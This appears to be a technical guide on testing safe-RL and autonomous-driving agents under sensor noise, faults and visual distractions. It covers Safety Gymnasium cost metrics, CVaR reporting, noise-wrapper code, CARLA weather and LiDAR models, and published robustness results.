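The cost counts the steps spent inside a zone. Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* gives a formula in which the cost grows towards the centre of the zone, but a default setting described in Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* turns every cost into 0 or 1 per step. Ten steps at the edge therefore add as much cost as ten steps through the middle. If noise makes the car stay longer inside a zone, its cost rises even if it enters no more zones, so a tester should also count entries.

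Step length also changes the score. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) made the simulator's time step 2.5 times longer to speed up learning, following two earlier papers. At the same speed, the crossing would then take 8 steps, for a cost of 8 instead of 20. Scores from studies with different time steps are not comparable, even if the studies use the same cost limit of 25.

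### What the agent observes

The default "lidar" is the computed pseudo-lidar described earlier, not a simulated laser. For each kind of object, it has 16 readings, one for each direction around the robot, which give the closeness of the nearest object. With the default range of 3 m, the reading for an object at distance $D$ is

$$o = 1 - \frac{D}{3},$$

or 0 if there is nothing within range. In the example, the goal reads 0.5, and the hazard zone reads 0.8 at first and 0.93 when the car enters it. (Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* gives the formula the other way round, as distance divided by range, so it is worth printing a few readings before adding noise.)

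These units matter when choosing a noise level. An error of 0.05 in a lidar reading moves a hazard by 15 cm, three quarters of its radius. The same error is trivial in the vertical acceleration, which is 9.81 when the robot is at rest. Adding noise of the same size to all 72 numbers therefore mostly tests robustness to lidar errors. A tester should scale the noise for each sensor and state whether the test clips noisy lidar readings to the range from 0 to 1.

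Neighbouring readings also depend on each other. In a sample observation in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, a single object produces a reading of 0.934 in one direction and readings of 0.085 and 0.848 in the directions on either side. The two outer readings add up to the middle one because the simulator spreads each object over neighbouring directions. Adding independent noise to each reading breaks this pattern and produces combinations that did not occur in training. Moving the object slightly and recomputing its readings gives a more realistic position error.

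Noise, constant offsets, frozen or late readings, and adversarial shifts are easy to apply to vector observations. Moving all 16 readings along by one place simulates a heading error of 22.5 degrees. Setting the 16 hazard readings to zero hides every hazard zone but leaves the goal visible. Fog and glare have no equivalent in vector observations, and distractions barely have one, because each set of readings covers only one kind of object. A new kind of object placed on the floor would therefore not appear in the observation. Robust Gymnasium, the suite by Gu and colleagues, has ready-made code for disturbing observations.

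A "natural" lidar option casts rays through the simulated scene and returns the distance to whatever each ray hits, or −1 if it hits nothing. This is closer to a real sensor but makes the task much harder. A tester who adds noise to the readings also has to leave the −1 values unchanged, because they are not distances.

Camera versions of the tasks supply a colour image from the front of the robot, so agents can be tested with blur, changes in brightness, blocked areas, unfamiliar colours and distracting objects. The camera does not cover the full circle that the lidar does, so a camera agent and a vector agent face different problems even without noise. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that switching Car Goal to images makes it harder. The ordinary tasks consist of simple coloured shapes, but Ji and colleagues also added more realistic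 building sites and racetracks with barriers and grass.

### Published scores as a starting point

Ji and colleagues compared algorithms in 2023 with a cost limit of 25. Each cell below gives average reward, then average cost.

| Algorithm | Point Goal, level 1 | Car Goal, level 1 | Car Goal, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 / 48.20 | 32.57 / 58.91 | 31.59 / 215.74 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.46 / 37.62 | 14.57 / 9.84 | 0.59 / 16.81 |
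| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 / 22.87 | 27.49 / 27.28 | 3.27 / 47.18 |
| FOCOPS | 14.77 / 32.95 | 17.58 / 23.22 | 3.28 / 23.01 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that ignores cost. PPO-Lag adds the Lagrange multiplier to PPO, and TRPO-Lag adds it to TRPO, which restricts how far each update can change the policy. FOCOPS also restricts its updates and enforces the cost limit in the same step.

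No algorithm in the table meets the limit on all three tasks. PPO-Lag is well within it on Car Goal 1 but exceeds it on Point Goal 1, while TRPO-Lag does the opposite. A clean score therefore has to come from the same robot and task as the robustness test.

Car Goal 2 is a poor first test for these agents because the two that meet the limit earn about a tenth of PPO's reward or less. On Car Goal 1, reward has room to fall and cost has room to rise. A tester with a stronger agent can move to Car Goal 2.

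Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, trained stronger agents that learn a model of the world and use it to plan. These reached nearly zero cost on several Safety Gymnasium tasks, from both vector and camera observations. The eight baselines in *CRAX* still include PPO-Lag, from 2019, and FOCOPS, from 2020. They also include a version of PPO that receives its remaining cost allowance as an extra input. *SHAPO* (2026) found that an algorithm with this kind of input had the lowest cost rate of the existing methods on Point Goal 1, and *SHAPO* lowered that rate further without losing reward. A tester who perturbs such an agent has to decide whether to keep the allowance accurate, because it can reveal violations that the agent's noisy sensors may have missed.

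Results on harder problems are much weaker. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trained agents that had to infer the safety rules from expert behaviour. On Car Button 1, the paper's method had a cost of 55.80 and a reward of −0.62. On Point Goal 1, two comparison methods cut cost by 91% but kept only 14% and 20% of the baseline reward, which is too little for a useful robustness test.

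### What an average cost hides

Suppose an agent has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 250 in the other 10, where it spends a quarter of each episode inside a hazard. Its average cost is 25, so it meets a limit of 25. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same average but never spends that long inside a hazard.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, address this by measuring $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. They count an agent as safe in the tail only if its $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is within the limit. The first agent above has a $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ of 250 and the second has 25. They used the measure on five standard algorithms and three Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks to find agents that were safe on average but not in their worst episodes.

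A perturbation can make the tail much worse without breaking the limit. If an agent has 5 bad episodes in 100 on clean observations and 10 with noise, each with a cost of 250, its average rises from 12.5 to 25. It passes both times, although serious failures have doubled. (Agents often have less room than this, since an optimal policy tends to use up its cost allowance.)

Measuring the tail of the cost distribution also takes many episodes. If one episode in ten incurs a high cost and the rest incur none, a test of ten episodes has a 35% chance of including no bad episodes and giving an average cost of zero. The 128 episodes in *CRAX* would almost certainly include some bad ones, but $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$ would still be an average over only about 13 episodes.

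### Why a reward-to-cost ratio misleads

Dividing reward by cost gives a single score, but that score doesn't account for the cost limit. Ji and colleagues used such a ratio to compare their code with other versions of the same algorithms. An agent with reward 20 and cost 40 has the same ratio, 0.5, as one with reward 5 and cost 10, but only the second meets a limit of 25. If noise changed the first result into the second, the ratio would stay the same even though the agent had lost three quarters of its reward.

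This affects real comparisons too. On Car Goal 1, TRPO-Lag has a higher ratio than FOCOPS (1.01 against 0.76), even though TRPO-Lag is slightly over the cost limit and FOCOPS is within it. The ratio is also undefined at zero cost and misleading when the reward is negative. *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out that the reward on Goal can be negative if the robot moves away from its target. With a reward of −2, raising the cost from 10 to 40 improves the ratio from −0.2 to −0.05.

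### What to report instead

A test report should give average reward and average cost together, for both clean and perturbed runs, alongside the cost limit. It should also give the share of episodes over the limit and $\text{CVaR}_{0.1}$, and preferably the cost of every episode so that readers can check the tail. On Goal, reporting how many goals the agent reached and how many hazard zones it entered makes the scores easier to interpret. Cost rates measured during training, such as those in *SHAPO*, belong in a separate column because they include mistakes the agent made while learning.

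Reward and cost together also help to identify the failure, as route completion and collisions do in CARLA. A fall in both suggests that the robot has slowed down or stopped, and a rise in cost alone suggests that it is driving through hazards to reach its goals. If reward falls and cost rises, the robot may have lost track of both goals and hazards. A robot that never moves is a useful baseline on Goal. It earns no reward, and it incurs no cost because the original code checks that no episode starts with one. If noise pushes an agent's reward and cost close to zero, the agent may easily meet the cost limit, but it has stopped doing the task.

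## Adding noise and faults to camera, LiDAR and vector data

At every step, code called a wrapper copies the observation from the simulator, alters the copy and passes it to the agent. The scoring still uses the true state.

### A wrapper for both simulators

In Safety Gymnasium, the experimenter's own code usually runs the loop of observations and actions. CARLA's benchmarks run the loop themselves and call the agent whenever they need a driving command. Wrapping the agent instead of the simulator works in both cases:

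```python
class PerturbedAgent:
    def __init__(self, agent, corrupt, severity, sensors,
                 start_chance, duration, seed):
        # store the settings under the same names, then:
        self.rng = RandomGenerator(seed)
        self.steps_left = 0

    def act(self, observation):
        altered = deep_copy(observation)
        if self.steps_left == 0 and self.rng.random() < self.start_chance:
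            self.steps_left = self.duration
            self.pattern = draw_pattern(self.rng)  # e.g. where the mud sits
        if self.steps_left > 0:
            for name in self.sensors:
                altered[name] = self.corrupt(altered[name], self.severity,

self.pattern, self.rng)
            self.steps_left -= 1
        return self.agent.act(altered)
```

In CARLA, the observation is a set of named readings, one for each sensor. In Safety Gymnasium, it is usually a single list of numbers, so each name must refer to a range of positions in the list, such as the 16 that hold the hazard readings. Reward, cost and infractions never pass through the wrapper, so it can't change them by accident.

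Camera pixels are usually stored as eight-bit whole numbers from 0 to 255. In that format, adding 10 to 250 gives 4, so adding noise directly puts black specks in a bright sky. The wrapper should convert the pixels to decimals between 0 and 1, add the noise, clip the result to that range and convert back. A good check is a run at severity zero, which should reproduce the clean score apart from the simulator's random variation.

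The wrapper also needs its own random generator with a fixed seed. Two agents tested with the same seed then get the same noise at the same step, although their images soon differ because they drive differently.

### Describing a fault completely

"Gaussian noise, severity 5" is not a full description of a test. A reader needs six settings to repeat it.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Type | The formula, or the library function and its version |
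| Severity | The values behind the level number, such as the standard deviation of the noise |
| Share of steps affected | The percentage of observations that the wrapper alters |
| Persistence | How long each fault lasts, and whether its pattern stays the same |
| Sensors affected | Which sensors, and whether they share one fault or each have their own |
| Training exposure | Whether the agent trained on this type of fault, and at what severities |

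Many image libraries grade the severity of corruption from 1 to 5, but level 5 of one type can do far more harm than level 5 of another. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran the driving model UniAD on recorded drives and checked its planned paths for collisions. The collision rate was 0.29% on clean images. At level 5, it was 0.32% in fog, 0.33% with altered brightness, 0.95% with Gaussian noise and 0.97% in snow. The effect of a corruption also depends on the agent. The same fog raised UniAD's average path error from 0.94 m to 1.03 m, but raised that of another model, ST-P3, from 3.28 m to 5.77 m.

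Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, measure severity by the damage to the data. Each pixel or LiDAR grid cell has a damage value $M$ between 0 (untouched) and 1 (destroyed), and the severity $K$ is the average as a percentage:

$$K = 100 \times \overline{M}.$$

Mud that completely hides 30% of an image has a severity $K$ of 30%, and so does dimming with a damage value of 0.3 at every pixel. This puts different faults on one scale, but faults with the same $K$ may not be equally dangerous, because hiding 5% of an image matters much more if that part contains the traffic light.

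The share of steps affected and the persistence need separate figures. Suppose a run lasts 50 seconds at ten observations a second, and the wrapper alters 10% of them. If it picks single observations at random, the agent usually gets a clean one a tenth of a second later. If it alters 50 in a row, a car at 5 metres per second drives 25 m on bad data. With a start chance $p$ and a duration of $L$ steps, the wrapper above alters this share of the steps in a long run:

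$$\text{share} = \frac{L}{L + (1-p)/p}.$$

For example, $p = 0.01$ and $L = 11$ give 10%. Severity can also change during a fault. Fang and colleagues raised the severity of a contrast fault over ten frames and lowered it over the next ten. The same wrapper can produce frozen and late frames if it also stores past observations.

The number of affected sensors determines what a test measures. Zollicoffer and colleagues caused up to five CARLA sensors to fail at once, but always left at least one working. Their test shows whether an agent can use the remaining good data, but not how it copes when every sensor is faulty.

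Whether an agent trained with a fault often affects its test results more than any other setting. Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.15 to the observations of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. PPO's performance fell faster when the noise appeared only at test time than when the agent had also trained with it. Comparing an agent that trained on a fault with one that didn't is still useful, but it mostly measures the benefit of that training.

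### Camera corruptions

In the formulas below, $x_c(u,v)$ is the brightness of colour $c$ in column $u$ and row $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Clip" means setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Gaussian noise adds a new random number to every pixel and colour:

$$\tilde{x}_c(u,v) = \operatorname{clip}\big(x_c(u,v) + \sigma\varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

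The open-source library imagecorruptions, which Fang and colleagues used for fog, snow and brightness, sets $\sigma$ to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 for its five levels of Gaussian noise. At level 5, the noise pushes nearly one in five mid-grey values to 0 or 1.

Occlusion covers part of the image with a colour $q$. The mask $m$ is 1 where the cover is solid, 0 where there is none, and in between where it is see-through:

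$$\tilde{x}_c(u,v) = \big(1 - m(u,v)\big)\,x_c(u,v) + m(u,v)\,q_c.$$

Tao and colleagues imitate mud on the lens with two to four see-through ellipses that have darkened edges. Mud stays in the same place on the lens, so the wrapper should generate the mask once per fault and reuse it at every step. If the mask moves between steps, an agent that combines several frames can fill in the hidden parts, which makes the test much easier.

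Glare adds a bright spot with its centre at $(u_0, v_0)$, radius $r$ and strength $g$:

$$\tilde{x}_c(u,v) = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(x_c(u,v) + g \exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-u_0)^2 + (v-v_0)^2}{2r^2}\right)\right).$$

With $g = 1$, the centre turns white whatever its original value, and a pixel at distance $r$ brightens by 0.61. Glare from the sun moves across the image when the car turns, so a fixed spot models a reflection inside the lens better than it models sun glare.

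Brightness jitter multiplies the whole image by a random factor:

$$\tilde{x}_c(u,v) = \operatorname{clip}\big(b\,x_c(u,v)\big), \qquad b \sim \mathcal{U}(1-\delta,\, 1+\delta).$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, brightness ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original. The same formula and severity can produce two different faults. Using a new $b$ at every step makes the picture flicker, while keeping one $b$ for the whole run imitates a badly set exposure.

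A colour-channel shift moves the red part of the image $k$ pixels to the right and the blue part $k$ pixels to the left:

$$\tilde{x}_R(u,v) = x_R(u-k,v), \qquad \tilde{x}_G = x_G, \qquad \tilde{x}_B(u,v) = x_B(u+k,v).$$

The wrapper repeats the border pixels to fill the gaps at the edges. The corrupted image has coloured fringes around lane markings and vehicles, roughly like the chromatic aberration of a cheap lens. Tao and colleagues use "colour shift" for a different effect, a change in the balance of warm and cool tones, so the name alone does not identify the corruption.

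Image size affects severity too. If an agent halves the width and height of its images by averaging each block of four pixels into one, the standard deviation of independent noise halves. A channel shift of four pixels becomes a shift of two. A tester should therefore apply camera faults at the sensor's own resolution, before the agent resizes the images, and report that resolution.

### LiDAR corruptions

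Fog, rain and snow weaken a laser pulse on its way, so a LiDAR loses more distant points than near ones. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, use a simple formula for the chance that a point at distance $d$ survives:

$$P_{\text{surv}}(d) = e^{-\alpha d}.$$

The wrapper calculates each point's distance, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the point if the number is below $P_{\text{surv}}(d)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per metre, 90% of points survive at 10 m, 61% at 50 m ($e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$) and 37% at 100 m.

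Lambertenghi and colleagues tried 72 camera and LiDAR perturbations live on a car, and they chose this approximation because full physical models were too slow to run there. They also add false points close to the sensor, where real fog and snow reflect some of the light straight back. The formula treats all surfaces alike, although a real LiDAR stops detecting dark surfaces sooner than bright ones. The study's library also has a snow model that uses each point's intensity and distance.

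A suitable value of $\alpha$ depends on the range of the LiDAR data the agent uses. The agents that Tao and colleagues tested receive LiDAR data as a grid that covers 32 m ahead of the car. With $\alpha = 0.01$, no part of that grid loses more than about 30% of its points. The same setting would be much harsher for an agent that relies on points 100 m away.

The wrapper also imitates dirt on the LiDAR's cover by deleting every point within a chosen range of angles. It imitates range error by moving each point a random distance along the line from the sensor. Tao and colleagues also scatter dust-like false readings into empty grid cells, making them rarer at greater distances because a real LiDAR's beams spread out.

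### Built-in noise, weather or filters in CARLA

CARLA offers two alternatives to a filter in a wrapper: noise settings on the sensors themselves and weather settings for the whole scene.

| Method | What it changes | What stays clean | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor settings | LiDAR point loss and range error, errors in satellite position and motion readings, some camera lens and exposure effects | The scene | Steady background error in every run |
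| Weather settings | Rain, puddles, fog, clouds and the height of the sun in the rendered scene | LiDAR readings and tyre grip | A consistent change in how everything looks |
| Filters in a wrapper | Any data that reach the agent | Everything in the simulator | Sensor faults with an exact size, start and end |

Testers can easily change sensor settings in their own programs, but the benchmarks create the sensors themselves, so changing the settings there requires editing the benchmark's code. The camera has no setting for random pixel noise. By default, the LiDAR already drops 45% of points at random, even in a supposedly clean run. If the wrapper then applies $\alpha = 0.01$, only about a third of the original points at 50 m remain ($0.55 \times 0.61 \approx 0.34$).

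Changing the weather settings gives the most coherent images because the simulator renders the scene again, so wet roads reflect headlights and fog hides distant cars before near ones. But CARLA's weather does not affect LiDAR. A simulated storm therefore degrades only the camera data, which can make an agent that uses both sensors look more robust than it would be in a real storm. Adding the point-loss filter to the LiDAR partly corrects this. The agent may also have seen similar weather in training, since Bench2Drive's training set covers many kinds.

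A filter gives exact control and can start or stop at any step, but a simple one does not know how far away things are. A flat grey haze over the image fades a pedestrian at 5 m as much as a building at 100 m. CARLA can also supply the true depth $z$ of each pixel, which allows a better fog filter:

$$\tilde{x}_c = x_c\,e^{-\beta z} + A_c\,(1 - e^{-\beta z}).$$

Here $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ sets its thickness. Filters are the best choice for simulating broken or dirty sensors. For bad weather, it makes sense to use CARLA's weather for the cameras and a filter for the LiDAR.

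### Noise on vector observations

The scale problem in Car Goal's readings also affects legged robots, whose observations mix joint angles with joint speeds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts an angle reading in radians by almost 6 degrees, but makes little difference to a speed reading of 10 radians per second.

A common remedy is to record clean runs, calculate the standard deviation $s_i$ of each reading $o_i$, and scale the noise to it:

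$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i + k\,s_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Suppose a hazard reading in Car Goal has a standard deviation of 0.3. With $k = 0.1$, the noise is 0.03, which shifts the hazard's apparent position by about 9 cm. This scaling adds too little noise to readings that hardly change. A wheeled robot's vertical acceleration stays close to 9.81, so it gets almost no noise, although a real accelerometer would have some.

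The opposite problem arises with agents that rescale each reading to a standard deviation of 1 before it enters the network, because an error in the least important reading may then do the most damage. An error of 0.1 in vertical acceleration is small compared with 9.81. But if that reading had a standard deviation of only 0.01 in training, the error becomes 10 standard deviations after rescaling, far outside the range of the training data.

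Specifying the noise in physical units avoids both problems. For example, the tester can choose a 10 cm position error and a 2-degree heading error, then convert them into changes in the readings. Adding noise to one group of readings at a time is also useful, because the tester can then tell which group caused a drop in the total score.

### Robust Gymnasium and safe-control-gym

Robust Gymnasium (Gu et al., ICLR 2025) includes more than 60 control and robot tasks. Users can disturb observations, actions and the environment, for example by changing gravity or the length of a robot's torso. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and users can combine them. They can occur at every step, at fixed intervals or at random times.

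In one experiment, a language model chose false readings for a four-legged robot controlled by PPO. Feeding them to the robot every 100 steps lowered its performance more than doing so every 500 steps.

The suite's safety tasks come from Safety MuJoCo, a separate collection from Safety Gymnasium. In these tasks, robots must, for example, stay below a speed limit or avoid falling. Gu and colleagues compared two safe-learning algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a two-legged walking robot. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to either the robot's actions or the cost signal. CRPO's performance fell quickly, while PCRPO was more robust and even performed better with noise than without it.

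These results are weak evidence of how a trained agent copes with bad sensors. The noise was present during training as well, so the experiment partly measures how well each algorithm learns from noisy data. Noise in the cost signal can affect only training, unless the agent also takes its cost as an input. Neither comparison disturbed the robot's observations, so the effect of bad sensor data on a trained agent in Safety Gymnasium still has to be tested.

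The earlier suite *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) simulates two simpler machines, a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor drone that moves in one or two dimensions. It can add three kinds of disturbance to actions or observations: white noise, which changes at every time step; a step change, which switches on and stays; and an impulse, which is a brief spike. All three are worth copying in any vector test, because an agent that averages its readings over time can remove much of the white noise but none of the constant offset from a step change.

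Yuan and colleagues also found that robustness to one disturbance may not carry over to another. In the cart-pole task, an agent trained against adversarial changes to its actions coped well with random action noise but less well with a different pole length. Older control methods that use a model of the system seemed less affected by pole length but handled action noise no better than the agent. The published comparison did not include noisy observations, although the suite supports them.

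### Camera and LiDAR faults on Longest6

In August 2026, Tao and colleagues tested CARLA agents that combine camera and LiDAR data in different ways, to see how they drive when one or both sensors are faulty. Their system, VG-SAF, estimates how unreliable each region of the image and the LiDAR grid is. It then gives less weight to damaged regions and relies more on the less faulty sensor. TransFuser, the strongest of the other agents, also combines the two sensors but doesn't estimate how unreliable each region is.

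The experiment used CARLA 0.9.10 and the 36 Longest6 routes, which average 1.5 km. For each route, Tao and colleagues randomly picked one of eight camera faults and one of five LiDAR faults. They applied the camera fault, the LiDAR fault or both to every frame, and ran all 36 routes three times. A fault that lasts a whole route affects many situations. In version 2 of Longest6, each route has 5 to 21 dangerous scenarios, according to *CLEAR* (2026).

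The table gives the average driving score and its standard deviation over the three runs.

| Agent | Camera faulty | LiDAR faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 ± 6.1 | not reported | not reported |
| LiDAR only | not reported | 16.8 ± 6.5 | not reported |
| Equal weight for both sensors | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
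| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

VG-SAF leads TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. Each result comes from only three runs, and the leads are about 1.7 to 2.6 times their standard error, so chance could explain part of them. With both sensors faulty, TransFuser still completed 77% of the average route, but its infraction penalty left it with only about a third of its points.

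The larger problem is that Tao and colleagues report no scores without sensor faults. VG-SAF may also drive better with perfect sensors, so part of its lead may have nothing to do with faults. The missing results for the single-sensor agents would have helped, because a LiDAR fault cannot affect a camera-only agent. That agent's score would show how well a car drives if it ignores the broken sensor.

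VG-SAF was trained on all 13 types of fault used in the test, though the test had new routes, new random draws and some severities beyond the training range. Tao and colleagues gave the other agents the same driving data, but do not say whether those agents were also trained on the faults.

A separate test used random and elliptical masks that did not exactly match any of the training faults. When the masks damaged about half the data from both sensors, the typical error in the planned path was about 1.3 m without VG-SAF's weighting and 0.3 m with it. This is good evidence that the weighting works on unfamiliar damage, although path error predicts driving scores poorly.

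There are no driving scores for individual faults, and each camera fault occurred on only four or five routes per run on average. VG-SAF's estimate of unreliability rose to 37.5 times its level with clean input when the camera failed completely, but only to 1.1 times with a colour shift. It is still unknown whether the car drives safely with shifted colours.

### Gaussian noise on ten Bench2Drive routes

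In November 2026, Fang and colleagues tested whether an agent can recover by adjusting itself while it drives, a technique called test-time adaptation. Their method changes few of the network's parameters, such as 30,208 of UniAD's 131.8 million. It uses two signals that need no human labels: how uncertain the agent is about the objects around it, and how far its last predicted position was from where the car actually went. It discards any change that increases this prediction error.

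Most of the experiments used recorded data, but five agents also drove in CARLA on Dev10, the ten-route subset of Bench2Drive. Each agent drove with clean images, with Gaussian noise at severity 5, and with the same noise plus adaptation. Each cell below lists the three results in that order.

| Agent | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Routes with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.00 / 68.63 / 74.24 | 70 / 40 / 60 | 20 / 40 / 30 |
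| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 / 40.56 / 45.28 | 60 / 10 / 10 | 20 / 80 / 80 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 / 50.01 / 59.34 | 40 / 20 / 20 | 30 / 70 / 40 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 / 38.74 / 43.74 | 30 / 30 / 30 | 50 / 70 / 70 |
| TCP-traj | 54.56 / 52.14 / 56.01 | 20 / 20 / 30 | 60 / 70 / 60 |

Noise changed the ranking. SparseDriveV2 had the second-best clean score but lost 42 points, about half its total, when noise was added. TCP-traj had the lowest clean score but lost only 2.4 points and came second with noise. It still had a collision on seven of the ten routes, so its second place doesn't make it a good choice.

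The program that drives at constant speed without using its sensors scored 48.57 on Dev10. Under noise, SparseDriveV2 and DriveTransformer fell below that score, and TransFuser++ and TCP-traj were less than four points above it. A different team ran the constant-speed program, so small differences in score mean little, but only SimLingo was clearly still benefiting much from its sensors. TransFuser++ also has a LiDAR, and Fang and colleagues do not say whether they added noise to its readings too.

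Adaptation raised all five driving scores, by 3.9 to 9.3 points. Fang and colleagues also report the share of the loss that each agent recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{noisy}}{\text{clean} - \text{noisy}}.$$

This gives 160% for TCP-traj and 40% for TransFuser++, although TransFuser++ gained more than twice as many points. TCP-traj's percentage is high because it had lost few points to begin with, so the point scores are a better guide.

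Ten routes are only enough to detect a very large effect. A single route can change the average driving score by up to 10 points, so each of the five gains from adaptation could come from one route. SparseDriveV2's average score fell by 42 points, which is only possible if at least five routes got worse, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For an agent that succeeds on four of the ten routes, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 74%. The whole test covers only about 1.5 km, the length of one Longest6 route.

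The gains are probably also somewhat too high. When Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted driving score on these same routes. They describe their results as averages of three runs, but every success and collision rate in the CARLA test is a multiple of ten, which looks more like a single run. In their larger NAVSIM test, all seven planners improved, but the average recovery was only 9.3%. That test allowed only one adjustment before each plan, so it may understate how much adaptation can help over a longer drive.

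The results are strong evidence that heavy noise can ruin a good agent's driving, and weaker evidence that adaptation helps. They don't show whether TCP-traj or TransFuser++ performs better under noise. Running one agent through the three conditions on all 220 routes would give much firmer evidence. At the speed Jia and colleagues reported for VAD, that would take about six days on eight H800 processors.

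## Distracting objects and adversarial images in driving tests

The Gaussian noise in the Dev10 test changed every pixel independently, whereas a distraction, such as a cloud or a crowd walking along the pavement, has a shape and often moves predictably. So an agent's score under noise is weak evidence of how it will handle distractions or adversarial images.

### Why agents learn distractions

Many agents compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and use it to choose their actions. One way to train the compression is reconstruction, in which a second network rebuilds the image from the representation and training reduces the average error per pixel.

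Independent noise has no pattern that a few numbers could describe, so training largely leaves it out of the representation. But encoding a drifting cloud's position and speed takes only a few numbers and removes a lot of pixel error. In an 84-by-84-pixel image, a distant pedestrian 3 pixels wide and 6 pixels tall covers 18 of 7,056 pixels, or about 0.3%. A representation that captures the clouds but omits the pedestrian can therefore have a very low error.

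Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used rewards instead of pixels to decide what to keep. Their method compares pairs of images $i$ and $j$ and minimises

$$J = \Big(\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}_i, \hat{P}_j\big)\Big)^2.$$

Here $z$ is the representation of an image, $r$ is the reward at that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\hat{P}$ is the predicted distribution of the next representation, and $W_2$ measures the distance between two such predictions. Training therefore gives two images similar representations if they lead to similar rewards now and later. For example, an image with a dark wall to the right of the car and one with a bright lorry in the same place should have almost the same representation, because the car has to avoid the same space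 in both.

The method keeps only information that affected the reward in training, so a robot trained this way to walk may ignore the objects it later has to pick up.

### From a highway test to recent world models

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on a highway in CARLA's Town 4. The car had 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each to drive as far as possible along the highway among 20 other vehicles. Five roof cameras gave it a 300-degree view that included clouds, shadows and buildings.

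After 100,000 training steps, their agent drove 179.0 m on average. SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method learning directly from pixels, drove 123.2 m. DeepMDP, which learns a representation by predicting rewards and future states, drove 106.7 m, although its crashes were less violent. Versions trained by reconstruction did poorly. None of these agents drove well, since 179 m is a short distance for 50 seconds on a highway. The agents were trained and tested amid similar distractions, so the experiment mainly shows which method learns best in a busy scene, not how a trained agent reacts to something new.

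Later papers, including *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), continued to use CARLA to test how well agents handle distractions. Kim, Ha and Kim (2025) introduced SPD in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*. The method makes two copies of each image, one slightly shifted and one heavily altered, for example with different colours. It trains the agent to represent both copies the same way and to infer from successive images which action it took.

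Kim and colleagues put moving coloured circles or real driving videos behind simulated robots. The table gives a walking robot's average scores over three training runs.

| Method | Trained and tested with circles | Trained and tested with video | Trained with circles, tested with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 37.1 | 32.7 | 57.8 |
| CURL | 917.4 | 811.9 | 407.6 |
| PAD | 861.7 | 72.5 | 835.3 |
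| SPD | 895.0 | 895.8 | 854.6 |

CURL learned well with video behind the robot but lost more than half its score when the video was new. PAD, which keeps adjusting during the test, handled unfamiliar video well but learned almost nothing when it trained with video. Exposure during training therefore matters as much for distractions as for noise. SPD did well in all three columns and best in CARLA scenes with changing light and weather, but the methods it beat date from 2018 to 2021.

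Work in 2026 has concentrated on world models, networks that predict what will follow an action so that an agent can plan or train on the predictions. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) removed image reconstruction from Dreamer, a well-known world-model agent. The modified agent matched Dreamer on plain scenes and did substantially better with distractors or natural video. *TaskSense* (2026) keeps reconstruction but first filters out irrelevant parts of the image, and it beat DreamerV3 on every task with a distracting background.

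Dropping reconstruction altogether can lose useful detail, according to *StarWM* (2026), which reconstructs only the regions that seem relevant. It finds these partly by checking what responds to the agent's actions, which works poorly for objects that the robot moves only indirectly, such as a ball on a string. *CF-JEPA* (2026) plans using only what the agent can control. That would be dangerous in driving, because the agent has to brake when the car in front does, even though it doesn't control that car.

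### Placing distractions in a driving scene

Swapping the background is easy for a simulated robot but harder in CARLA, where the background is part of a three-dimensional town. Testers have four main options:

- They can change the sky and light, which alters shadows and reflections throughout the scene.
- They can add traffic or people that the car will never meet, such as a crowd on the pavement.
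- They can put an unfamiliar object near the car's path but not in it.
- They can print a misleading picture on a billboard or bus stop.

To check that the correct driving stays the same, the tester can run an expert program such as PDM-Lite with and without the distraction.

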